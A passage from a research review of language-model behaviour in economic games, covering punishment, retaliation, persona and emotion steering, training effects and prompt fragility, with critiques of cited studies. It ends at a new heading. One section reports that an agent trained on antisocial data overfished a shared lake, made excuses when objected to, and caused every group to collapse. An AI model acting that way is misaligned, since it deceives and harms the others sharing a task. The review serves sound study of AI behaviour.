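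Two additional rounds after a defection could distinguish all three. In one, the model plays an ordinary game with a new partner. In the other, the model plays one last round with the original partner, knowing that the partner has to cooperate. Mutual cooperation still gives both players 3 points in this last round, but defecting gives the model 2 and the partner 0. Defecting would then lower the model's payoff by one point and the partner's by three, the same ratio as a fine in Herrmann and colleagues' public goods game.

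| Motive | New partner | Original partner, who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Cooperates | Defects |
| Self-protection | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Imitation | Defects | Defects |

The same final round with a partner who had never defected would show whether the model had understood the new payoffs.

Retaliation can also be a way to influence the partner's later behavior, in which case it should stop when the game is about to end. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found signs of this in two market games. They fitted equations to the choices and written reasoning of agents running on Gemini Pro, and the equations include no punishment in the last round because it has no further use. However, they told agents in one prompt to punish a partner who exploited them, so the agents did not come up with the punishment entirely on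 their own.

### Punishing players who wronged someone else

In a donor game, the victim of a stingy donor may never get a chance to retaliate. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes designed the game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) so that no two agents met twice. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. Each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw how the recipient had treated others, so they could refuse to help an agent that had been stingy.

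Refusing saves the donor's own resources, so it is not costly punishment. But a donor who refuses to help a stingy player can look stingy too. Theorists have shown that cooperation can last if players treat such a refusal as justified, which requires them to know whom the donor refused. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed increasingly elaborate rules of this kind, some of which depended on how a recipient's own recipients had behaved. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents developed little that was new, and GPT-4o agents grew more distrustful.

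Vallinder and Hughes then let agents pay to punish. This raised the scores of the Claude populations, which were already the highest, but not those of the other two models. Punishment therefore helped only the model whose agents already had rules about who deserved it. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the first generation started with.

Even in this experiment, an agent that paid to punish may have had a selfish reason. Agents were told to maximize their own units and that only the best-performing half would survive. A fine that takes more from its target than it costs the punisher improves the punisher's score relative to the target's. Letting every agent survive would remove this incentive.

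## The effect of personas, emotions and framing

Most of the experiments described so far gave the model no persona. But anyone who sets up an AI agent can describe it as a tough negotiator or a peacemaker, which might change how readily it punishes. In the ultimatum game, selfish personas make models offer much less, but affect rejections less strongly and less consistently. Prompts that tell a model to feel sad or disgusted usually make it reject more unfair offers. The same emotions make people reject more, and the models may have learned this from descriptions of the human experiments.

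### A one-phrase change

In 2023, Guo made GPT-4 fair or selfish with prompts that differed in a single phrase. The phrase mainly changed how GPT-4 reacted to lowered offers. When a selfish proposer had just lowered the offer, fair responders rejected the new one 37% of the time and selfish responders 8% of the time. When the proposer had just raised the offer, the rates were 4% and 0%.

In Guo's five-round prisoner's dilemma, the phrase affected exploitation more than retaliation. Fair and selfish players both tended to defect after their partner defected. But after defecting on a partner who cooperated, fair players tended to go back to cooperating, while selfish players rarely did. Cooperation stayed high only when both players were fair.

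### Five levels of a dark trait

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. Its personas varied in the Dark Factor of Personality, a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at others' expense and to justify doing so. Psychologists regard it as the common core of traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Seventeen open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters played a one-shot ultimatum game over €40. Every model made 1,000 decisions at each of five trait levels and another 1,000 without a persona, in each role and at each of two sampling temperatures, for a total of about 400,000 decisions. Temperature made almost no difference.

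Proposers could offer either an equal split or €8, and responders decided whether to accept €8. The human baseline came from 4,166 people in Germany who filled in a questionnaire about the trait and then played one of the two roles. Like the models, they played for imaginary money, so the comparison is more even than usual.

An earlier version, *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), includes the full prompts. Each prompt told the model that it represented a person with a personality defined by the Dark Factor, explained the scale from 1 to 5, and gave the person's level with a short description. It then described the game and asked for a decision, followed by a justification based on the person's traits.

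The table shows the models' average results. The figures for fair offers at level 4 and rejections at level 2 come from combining other numbers in the study.

| Level | Description in the prompt, shortened | Equal splits offered | Offers of €8 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rarely harms others and puts fairness first | 91% | 31% |
| 2 | Sometimes self-interested, but cautious about harming others | 77% | 22% |
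| 3 | Balances own interests with those of others | 42% | 8% |
| 4 | Puts own gain first and will exploit others | 18% | 14% |
| 5 | Ruthless, and may enjoy other people's suffering | 17% | 25% |

People who scored higher on the trait also made fewer fair offers. The rate fell from 90% in the lowest of five bands to 34% in the highest. The drop was about a third larger for the models, and Ferraz and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to the trait than people are. That conclusion depends on how well the prompts match the questionnaire scores. The level 5 description is extreme, and people in the top band may not have been that ruthless.

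Overall, the models offered an equal split 49% of the time and people did so 81% of the time. Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as a more selfish baseline in the models. But the researchers assigned the same number of simulated players to each trait level, whereas most of the people must have scored low on the trait, since their average was close to the 90% for the lowest band. The averages in the earlier version apparently include the runs without a persona, and comparing the two versions implies that models without a persona offered equal splits about 70% of the time.

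The averages also make the decline look more gradual than it was, because most models switched from fair to selfish offers at different levels. Twelve of the 17 models chose the selfish split more than 99% of the time at the highest levels, while three still made mostly fair offers at level 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which Ferraz and colleagues tested in a smaller experiment, always offered an equal split at levels 1 and 2 and never did at levels 3 to 5.

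### Who rejects the unfair offer

Models accepted the €8 offer 80% of the time and people 81% of the time, but this agreement is a coincidence. People with darker personalities were much more willing to pay to punish, as people's acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest band of the trait to the highest. Models with darker personas were not more willing, and acceptance was slightly higher at level 5 than at level 1.

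Ferraz and colleagues had predicted that darker personas would accept more offers, and they describe the human study as having found this in people. But their own analysis of the human data shows that people with darker personalities accepted fewer. Selfishness is a reason to take the money, but the trait also includes vindictiveness, which can be a reason to refuse it. For example, agreeing with the questionnaire statement "I tend to forgive the wrongs I have suffered" lowers a person's score. The descriptions given to the models mention selfishness, manipulation and harm, but not revenge.

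The models' rejections fell from level 1 to level 3 and then rose again, possibly because fair characters rejected offers on principle and ruthless ones rejected them out of malice. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training made models resist the most selfish descriptions. But models playing the proposer readily followed the same descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

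To explain why personas changed offers so much more than rejections, Ferraz and colleagues cite a finding from psychology that personality matters most in ambiguous situations. A proposer has to guess what the other player will accept, while a responder chooses between €8 and nothing. However, personality made a large difference when people faced the same choice as the responder.

The experiment's design could also explain this result. The proposer's prompt ended with a sample answer in which a person with a low trait level chose the equal split because they valued fairness. The responder's prompt had no example linking the trait to a decision. Responders also saw only one offer, 20% of the pie, so a persona that raised a model's minimum acceptable offer from 1% to 19% would not have changed its answer. Four of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested without personas had average minimums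 below 20%, so a persona would have had to raise their minimums above 20% to change their answers in this test.

The models justified their decisions differently even when they made the same choice. From level 1 to level 5, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%, and the share that mentioned cooperation fell from 62% to almost nothing. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models process the persona but do not act on it. A simpler explanation is that the models were repeating the prompt. The level 1 description contains the words "fairness" and "cooperation", and the level 5 description contains "personal gain". The models were also told to justify their decision in terms of the persona, and they wrote the justification after making the decision.

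### Wording that almost gives the answer

Ferraz and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions for five of the models to explain what the trait meant for each role. At level 1, the responder's description said that letting greed go unpunished enables more exploitation. At level 5, it said that the person saw no value in costly punishment and that turning down money was irrational. The prompt also told responders at every level that this was their only chance to punish greedy behaviour.

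With the original descriptions, the correlation between trait level and acceptance in these five models averaged −0.29, close to the human figure of −0.31. With the new ones it was 0.46, even though people who score high on the trait tend to reject. The gap between the models' acceptance rates and people's also widened in all five models. The wording of a persona can therefore change rejections substantially, at least when it comes close to stating the answer.

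This effect is larger than a change of label usually produces, because the new text changed the character's goal. When Teo gave the same fine four different names, the player's goal stayed the same.

### Personas compared with models

In the original experiment, the trait level explained 37% of the variation in proposers' choices but only 4% of the variation in responders' choices. Differences between models explained 23% for proposers and 42% for responders, and models reacting differently to the same persona explained another 22% and 26%. The decision to punish therefore depended more on which model was playing than on which persona it had.

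Acceptance of the €8 offer varied more between models than between personas. Averaged over the five personas, one model accepted it 20% of the time and five models accepted it every time. GPT-5.1 also accepted it at every trait level. The average acceptance rate across models varied by 23 percentage points between personas. But averaging across models partly cancels out opposite reactions, and a persona can still have a large effect on a single model. Qwen 2.5, for example, mostly accepted at the first three trait levels and mostly rejected at level 4.

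Models differ just as much without personas. In Li and Shirado's second-party game, some models almost never punished and others always did. The characters that Cross and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o had a smaller effect, though they roughly halved its rate of private punishment. The comparison is rough because the studies used different games, but a persona does not seem to override the differences between models.

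### Sadness and disgust

People's moods can affect whether they punish, even when those moods have nothing to do with the game. Sad or disgusted people reject more unfair ultimatum offers than people in a neutral mood. Tak and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models, and induced the emotions in two ways.

The first was a prompt. It told the model to pretend to feel the emotion and usually included examples of emotional text. Mozikov and colleagues had used emotional prompts in strategic games in 2024. The second method left the prompt alone and shifted the model's internal activity, much as Zhang and colleagues did with generosity. Using short texts labelled by emotion, Tak and colleagues found a direction in the model's activity that distinguished emotional text from neutral text. They then added it at chosen layers while the model was writing:

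new activity = old activity + β × direction

The direction has a length of one, so β sets the strength of the push. Suitable values were between 20 and 40 for Qwen3-4B and between 80 and 100 for the larger Qwen3-8B.

The models then responded to 47 unfair splits of sums between $5 and $15. Qwen3-4B rejected more of them under sadness and disgust, and most of the other models shifted in the same direction. The main exception was Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose shifts were weaker or went the other way. Tak and colleagues report these changes in standard deviations, so they can be compared with changes on other tasks, but they do not show how many more offers the models rejected.

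Across all tasks, prompts tended to have stronger effects than directly changing the models' internal activity, but those effects were hard to moderate. Models prompted to feel even mild fear never gambled. The effects of changing internal activity depended more on the payoffs but were less reliable.

The models' written reasoning also differed between the methods. After an anger prompt, Qwen3-8B wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be angry, then reasoned about what an angry person would choose. When the researchers instead pushed its internal activity towards fear, it wrote that it was shaking and did not mention pretending. A model that rejects more offers after a sadness prompt may therefore only be predicting how a sad person would respond.

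Tak and colleagues suggest that knowledge of this kind may explain why the results were so consistent, since the ultimatum game is widely studied. Their results on other tasks give this some support. For example, anger makes people recommend less welfare assistance, but it often made the models recommend more. Still, the models got some other effects right, so how well known a task is only loosely predicts whether the models will match people on it.

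Pushing the model's internal activity seems less open to this objection, because no instruction mentions an emotion. But it could raise rejections simply by disrupting the model, since a model that normally accepts most unfair offers will reject more of them if its answers become more random. Both methods made the models' choices slightly less consistent, and some of the fearful reasoning was nearly incoherent. Pushing the activity equally hard in a random direction would show how much of the increase comes from disruption.

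Anger also made Qwen3-4B recommend harsher punishments in short legal cases. The model gave up nothing by recommending a sentence, so this is not evidence about costly punishment. The researchers also chose the emotion here, unlike in the experiment where Liu and colleagues asked models to report their own feelings.

### What steerability implies for the four explanations

The results for GPT-4o count against the idea that models have absorbed fairness as a fixed rule, since a persona should then hardly affect whether they punish. Models may instead have learned how fair, selfish and vindictive people each respond to unfairness, with the persona determining which pattern they follow. This explanation is hard to test because it could fit almost any persona effect.

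A model can be both strongly steerable and calculating in its self-interest if the persona sets the goal and the model works out how to achieve it. A character that cares only about its own money should then take the €8, while one that cares about fairness might not. The fall in rejections between levels 1 and 3 fits this explanation, but the later rise fits only if the model treats hurting the other player as part of the goal.

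The effect of trained accommodation depends on whom the model is accommodating. A model trained to be helpful should follow its user's description of a character, even a harsh one, so it might punish an opponent severely to oblige the user. Strong steerability is evidence that models accommodate their users, but it gives no reason to expect leniency towards other players.

The contrast between sadness and the dark trait best fits the explanation that models retrieve learned responses. Most of the models tested for sadness reproduced its effect on rejections, which was published in 2007. On average, the models tested for the dark trait did not reproduce its link with rejection, which was reported much more recently, after a review of related traits had found no consistent link. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models. Common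 beliefs could also produce this pattern without any knowledge of the experiments, since most people would probably guess, as Ferraz and colleagues did, that a selfish person takes the money.

None of this shows much about how a model acts without a persona. A model told to act as a certain kind of person can portray that person well regardless of how it would behave without the instruction.

Removing the persona does not necessarily produce a neutral prompt. When Ferraz and colleagues removed it, they told the model to consider only the expected acceptance and payoff and not to introduce any values. These instructions encourage calculation and discourage punishment on principle. The responder's version of the prompt, as printed, also includes a question meant for the proposer, about which split the model would propose. The two versions of the study imply that models without a persona accepted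 about 82% of the unfair offers, but because of those instructions, the figure is a poor indication of how the models ordinarily behave.

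## Differences between model families and the effect of training

The choice of model affects punishment more than the choice of persona. Models from different developers also behave differently in games, but the largest comparison between developers measured cooperation and published no punishment rates. It also can't show what causes the differences, because the developers' models differ in so many ways at once. A few experiments come closer to identifying a cause by changing only the training of a single model, but hardly any of them let the model pay to punish.

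### Cooperation by developer and generation

Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models. Average cooperation across ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The study's forgiveness rates come from the same ten games. A meta-analysis that Affonso cites found that people cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

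The table shows the three developers with the most models in the study.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
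| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models and rose with each generation of Google's. The larger models followed neither trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. The figures for the larger models are less precise because each comes from fewer than 100 trials. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 26% to 46%.

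From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell to an eighth of its earlier level, while defection rose from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The figure of 33 is GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by that of GPT-5 Nano.

Affonso also reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the 25 models' average cooperation. But there are seven developers, three with only one model each, and randomly assigning the models to groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. The evidence that developers differ is therefore weaker than the contrast between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano suggests.

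Some of the differences also come from the opponents, since the larger models played only scripted programs. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated in the previous round about 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6's. If Opus's opponents had cooperated as often as Haiku's, and Opus had responded to each move as it did, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first, compared with 37% for Haiku. The gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to 12. This calculation probably overcorrects, because programs such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player who cooperates, so Opus's own cooperation partly caused its opponents' higher cooperation rate.

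### From cooperation to punishment

Models from all three developers rarely cooperated after a partner defected. Anthropic's models did so 4 to 9% of the time, OpenAI's 1 to 18% and Google's 0 to 11%. The models differed far more in how they treated partners who had cooperated, so a developer's cooperation rate is a poor guide to how its models treat defectors. A low rate after defection is not always retaliation, since GPT-5 Nano defected about as often on partners who had cooperated.

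Affonso had the models play the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. The published results show that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the total as proposers, but they don't include how often any model rejected an offer or paid to punish. The dataset is public, so other researchers could calculate those rates.

Models from the same developer can differ in whether they punish at all. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, two of the seven Qwen models tested, all made by Alibaba, never paid to fine another player, while the other five did.

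Even a reliable difference between developers would not show that alignment training caused it, because models from two companies differ in size, training text, human feedback and reasoning training. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models resemble one another because of constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and compares answers using a written list of principles. Affonso acknowledges, however, that the data cannot establish the cause. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* points out that the text of a developer's principles does not reveal how a model weighs them against payoffs, so reading the principles would not identify the cause either.

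Affonso varied only one factor within a model, whether it reasoned before each move. Turning reasoning on lowered average cooperation by half a percentage point in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning during play therefore explains little of the variation here, although training a model to reason might still change how it plays when it answers without reasoning.

Developers' own tests can involve quite different decisions. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business. A good score would not show whether the model would give up profit to hurt a supplier who had cheated it.

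### The same model before and after instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version avoids most of these problems, because the two share an architecture and the same original training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) makes this comparison for Llama 3 8B in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper uses the logit lens, which converts the model's internal activity after each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

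In the tuned model, the probability of "Cooperate" rose to 95% in the late layers, then fell to 39% in the final layer. In the base model, it reached about 99% and stayed high. Tuning therefore seems to have restrained an existing tendency to cooperate.

The tuned model's 39% is its probability of cooperating with a partner who has just defected, because the prompts described 5 to 24 earlier rounds in which both players had repeatedly defected. The base model's figure comes from an earlier set of prompts. If those prompts described the same kind of history, tuning made this model much less forgiving.

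The effect disappeared, however, when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. The lens also compares only those two words, so the base model may have given "Cooperate" a higher probability regardless of what the partner had done.

Other comparisons found mixed effects of training on cooperation. Liu, Du and colleagues found that further training reduced cooperation in repeated games when players could see a long history. But Teo found that instruction-tuned Qwen models made higher opening contributions in the public goods game than the base models, by about 12% of the endowment. Players could not pay to punish others in either comparison.

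Shapira and colleagues link assistant training more directly to retaliation, though they studied how well models predict people's choices. In the first round of a bargaining game, the tuned model predicted better in 61 of 93 pairs of base and tuned models. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 of 86 pairs. This fits their explanation that training suppresses retaliation, since players have nothing to retaliate against in the first round.

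But their measure is a correlation between predictions and choices, which does not show the direction of the errors. A tuned model could score badly by overestimating either how much people forgive or how much they retaliate. In one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. This suggests that training moved the predictions towards textbook answers, which can be uncooperative.

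### Training on game rewards

Some researchers train models on the games themselves to teach them a moral rule. Tennant and colleagues (2024) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a program calculated the reward from the players' moves rather than from human ratings. They tried several rewards, according to *MoralReason* (2025), including a utilitarian one based on an action's consequences and a deontological one based on whether the action breaks a rule.

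Both kinds of reward encourage cooperation with a cooperative partner, but only the utilitarian kind can discourage retaliation. The utilitarian reward equals the two players' combined payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that total is 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. If the partner defects, retaliating in that round therefore lowers the reward by three points compared with cooperating. The other kind penalizes only defection against a partner who has just cooperated, so it does not discourage retaliation against a partner who defected.

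The trained models applied what they had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* argues that the training and test games were too alike to show that the models had learned a general moral rule.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a simpler method of training GPT-4o on examples of the desired choices. The examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. One version of the model copied the best choices for a purely selfish player, and another copied the choices of a player with moral preferences. A selfish second player defects whatever the first player does, so defecting against a defector in this game is not a sign of retaliation.

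Training on games may affect a model's behavior elsewhere. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model only on numerical games with moral rewards reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%. The reduction occurred after training on repeated public goods games, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games. It also depended on using games whose complexity suited the model's ability.

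A fall in harmful actions could accompany either more or less punishment. Fining a free rider harms the free rider, so a model that had learned to avoid harm in general might also stop punishing, but one that had learned to protect the group might punish more.

### Training on descriptions of AI users

A model's behavior can also change without any reward for playing well. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. They wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents, based on the same 1,625 situations. The sets differed in what most users were trying to do: help others, exploit others, advance their own legitimate goals, or just finish a task. They call the models trained on the first two sets prosocial and antisocial.

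The models then played a trust game. Each model had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The program tripled the amount sent, and the other player could return part of it. In some versions, the model first saw a record of how the other player had treated earlier partners. In others, a random device determined how much was returned, and the other player kept the rest.

| Record of ten exchanges | Who decides the return | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
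|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Generous | A user of an AI assistant | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Generous | A random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative | A person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative | A random device | $5.40 | $7.20 |

Antisocial training made the model much harsher towards people with a bad record. But sending them nothing saves money for a player who expects little back, so it is not costly punishment.

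Comparing the person with the random device partly tests whether the model was only protecting its money. Their records showed the same amounts, yet the antisocial model sent the device about $7 more than it sent the person. For the prosocial model, the difference was about $1. The antisocial model may have been withholding money because a person had chosen to exploit others. But it could also have distrusted the person without wishing to punish them, reasoning that someone who has cheated ten partners will probably cheat again, while a random device's past results are of little use in predicting the next one.

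Both models sent nothing after seeing three exploitative exchanges, but the prosocial model sent $4.30 after seeing ten, even though it had more evidence that the other player would keep the money. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo, an open model from another developer, the antisocial version again sent more to the device than to the person, but only $2 more.

In a second test, five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubled each month, up to 100 tons, so the agents could keep fishing indefinitely if each caught 10 tons a month. When one antisocial agent fished alongside four copies of the original model, it caught 23 tons in the first month on average, and all 15 groups ran out of fish within a year. With a prosocial agent instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

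This test measured harvests, and the agents had no way to fine or expel anyone. In one run described in detail, the others objected each time the antisocial agent caught too much, but it made excuses and did it again. More benevolent documents did not always lead to more cooperation. Groups made up entirely of prosocial agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the original model did so in all five.

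The experiment changed how a model treats people without using human feedback. Even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Two developers using the same feedback method could therefore produce models that respond differently to exploitation if their training texts described people differently.

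### Whether human feedback makes models too accommodating

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), GPT-4o played ultimatum games with greedy proposers and usually accepted their offers. The study attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because rewording the prompts barely changed the acceptance rate. Steady results across prompts suggest that the cause lies in the model, but they don't single out reinforcement learning from human feedback, because GPT-4o's original training text, size and every other stage of its training also stayed the same.

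If human feedback makes models too accommodating, a tuned model would be more generous and more lenient than it was before that training, even when punishing is free. Teo's tuned models made higher opening contributions, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a preference for rewards. Both results fit this prediction, but neither measures how feedback changed punishment.

Several instruction-tuned models punish far too often to fit the simple claim that feedback training makes models reluctant to punish. Without reasoning, all five models that Li and Shirado tested punished a player who took from someone else at least 95% of the time. Feedback training can have lowered these rates by at most five percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unequal split in the game that Liu, Dai and colleagues designed, so training can have lowered its rate only slightly there too.

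GPT-4o rarely punished when it was the victim, which suggests a narrower version of the claim. Human raters might well prefer an assistant that condemns unfairness to others but doesn't complain about its own treatment. However, the other four models readily punished as victims too, and their developers presumably also trained them to give answers that people like.

Tuned models do not always cooperate readily either. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Three larger tuned models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated in every round against copies of themselves when they answered without reasoning, but they stopped cooperating when paired with the small Llama model, which usually defected.

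Leniency can also come from a bias towards doing nothing, rather than from a tendency to please. Affonso cites work by Cheung and colleagues on moral dilemmas, in which feedback training strengthened this bias in models. The bias was 45 percentage points in the models and 5 in people. A model with such a bias would seldom pay to fine an offender, because keeping its money requires no action. It would look forgiving even if it gave no particular weight to the offender's interests.

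None of these studies had both a base model and its tuned version play a game in which they could pay to punish. This comparison is practical because some developers of open models, including OLMo's, release versions from several stages of training. Researchers could give each version the same unfair splits and raise the price of punishing from zero. If human feedback makes models punish less, punishment should drop at the stage that uses it, even when punishing is free.

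## Whether the games measure a stable disposition

Comparing models makes sense only if each model has a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond to the same kind of situation in the same way. A model disposed to punish may still punish a serious offence more than a slight one. But its choices should not depend on the order in which a prompt lists the options, and they should change when the payoffs differ from those in the textbook. In tests from 2026, many models did not meet these criteria. Other studies found consistent differences between models across many games. One linked cooperation in games to performance on realistic tasks, but it did not examine whether the amount a model punished was also linked to its performance.

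### Separating memory from calculation

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object to a study in which groups of models seemed to develop shared conventions. They argue that the models may only have been repeating published results from their training data, which would look the same. The objection applies equally to a model that rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game.

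Bin Tareaf tried to separate the two by changing what responders got for rejecting an offer. Responders saw offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100, with 20 games at each offer. A responder who rejected an offer got nothing under the normal rules and 40 points under the altered rules.

A payoff-maximiser accepts every offer under the normal rules. Under the altered rules, it rejects anything below 40 and accepts anything above 40, and at exactly 40 it does equally well either way. A responder that follows a memorised human script rejects offers below about a third of the pie under both sets of rules, because the script doesn't include the 40-point payment. An indifferent responder ignores the size of the offer and might accept everything or reject everything. Averaged over the nine offers, they would earn:

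| Responder | Points under normal rules | Points when rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximiser | 32.2 | 41.7 |
| Human script, rejecting 30 or less | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Indifferent, accepting everything | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| Indifferent, rejecting everything | 0 | 40.0 |

Under the altered rules, following the memorized script earns almost as much as careful calculation. It loses 7 points when the offer is 33 and 3 points when it is 37, and is the best choice for every other offer. Only responses to those two offers can distinguish memory from calculation, so the threshold is more informative than the score.

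In Bin Tareaf's original design, the same model made the offers and answered them. Seven of nine models never offered an amount for which following the script and following the payoffs would lead to different responses, so their responders' choices could not show which of the two they followed. The fixed schedule solved this problem. The next table lists the thresholds under the normal rules, then under the altered ones.

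| Response to the payment for rejecting | Models |
|---|---|
| Put the threshold where the payment requires | R1-Distill |
| Moved it part of the way | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Moved it the wrong way | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Acquired one near the human figure | Qwen3-32B (none to 30) |
| Never had one under the altered rules | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |
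| Did not move it | The other three |

R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason, rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when rejecting it would have given it 40.

The classifications of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral are debatable. Qwen3-32B's threshold is the highest offer it rejected. If Qwen2.5-7B's threshold is defined the same way, its threshold of 40 was as profitable as R1-Distill's, because a responder offered 40 gets 40 whether it accepts or rejects. Mistral became less willing to reject offers just as rejecting became profitable, which is indeed odd, but the change brought it closer to the most profitable threshold.

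The test also treats a threshold of about 40 as correct, which is true only for a responder that cares only about its own points. For a responder with an α of 0.5 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula and no discomfort at being ahead, accepting an offer of s points is worth s − 0.5(100 − 2s), or 2s − 50. This exceeds the 40 points for rejecting only when s is above 45, so the responder's threshold should rise from 25 to 45. A dislike of unfairness therefore predicts a higher threshold than self-interest does, and a model whose threshold stayed at the human figure showed neither motive.

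Some models also seemed to follow a script in the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always more profitable, which removed any reason to defect in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models tested showed this pattern.

A game's setup can also produce behavior that looks like retrieval from memory. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, agents had to agree on a name, and several models agreed almost at once. Every agent had seen the same names in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, five models that had agreed within 50 interactions needed 75 to 129. They still settled on a shared name, but the shared order had accounted for some of their speed.

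### Changes that leave the rules alone

Bin Tareaf also changed one feature of the prompt at a time. Some changes affected only the presentation, such as writing the persona as a table, telling the history as a story or listing the actions in the opposite order. Others affected the content, such as adding a selfish persona, using moral language or asking the model to reason first. The presentation changes significantly shifted behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, and the content changes did so in 56 of 111.

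A model can have a stable disposition and still be sensitive to content, since people also behave differently when an experimenter describes a choice in moral terms. But this sensitivity makes results hard to compare across studies. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, which many researchers would regard as a minor detail, lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

The figure of 8 in 71 could be too low, because most changed versions had only ten runs per model and a moderate shift could easily have gone undetected. It could also be too high, because Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, where behavior was most stable.

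Some changes in presentation had very large effects. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, from 85% to 27%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. The game itself was the same, so either model's cooperation rate under a single order is weak evidence of its attitude to its partner.

Larger models can be just as fragile. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models that they were strategic and wanted to maximize their payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph. The format made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5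 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds had little effect on GPT-5.2.

The names of the moves can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disguised the prisoner's dilemma in steps. They removed a hint about the equilibrium, described the task neutrally and rescaled the payoffs, and the larger models still cooperated nearly every time. When they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", all four models began to mix the two moves. The high cooperation rates apparently came from the word "Cooperate" rather than the structure of the game.

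### A game that differed from its description

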